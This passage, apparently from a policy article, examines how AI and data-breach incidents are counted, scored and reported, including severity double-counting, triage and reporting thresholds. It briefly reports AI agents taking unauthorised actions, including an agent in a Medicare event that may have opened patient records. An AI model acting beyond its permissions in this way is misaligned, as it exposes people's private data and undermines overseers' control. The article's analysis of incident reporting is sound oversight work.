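Both also depend on what counts as one incident. In one event that TechRadar's author lists, a malicious software package reached a security vendor and 14 other systems. At a score of 3.0 per incident, that event adds 45 points if it counts as 15 incidents and 3 points if it counts as one. The author says four leading AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but his own count is over 80.

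Real quantities, such as people affected or money lost, are safer to add up than severity scores, but they still need care. The breaches at Optus, Medibank and MediSecure affected about 9.5 million, 9.7 million and 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail. The total, 32.1 million, is far more than Australia's population at the time, which was about 24 million if Optus's 9.5 million customers were 40% of it. Many people must have been affected by more than one breach, so the total counts exposures rather than people.

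### Uses for a rough score

People still need some way to sort incidents, because no policymaker will read the reports on 1,600 of them. Even an unreliable rating can bring the likely worst cases to the top for a person to check. A rating that is too high wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but one that is too low may mean nobody ever looks at the incident, so whoever runs the list should also check a random sample of those rated negligible.

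Reporting rules need a threshold as well. The EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Developers have to decide early whether an incident qualifies, often before they know how much harm it did. A decimal score wouldn't help them with this, but a range might. For the Medicare event, an illustrative entry could be "1 or 2 on present evidence, up to 4 if the agent opened patient records", and a rule could require a report whenever the upper end is serious. Caution has drawbacks too. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may shut down far more than they need to.

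A reporting threshold based on harm alone would probably have missed the Medicare event, if the harm was as small as it seemed in September. Australia clearly wanted to be told, and Albanese complained about the delay. A rule that also required reports of serious control failures would cover such cases without anyone exaggerating the harm.

Marles called the impact of the Medicare event "relatively minor", while Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both can be right, because Marles was talking about the harm, and Albanese was also objecting to what the agent did and how long OpenAI took to report it. A common vocabulary would make such statements easier to compare. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed the need for consistent terms to classify incidents and common formats for reporting them.
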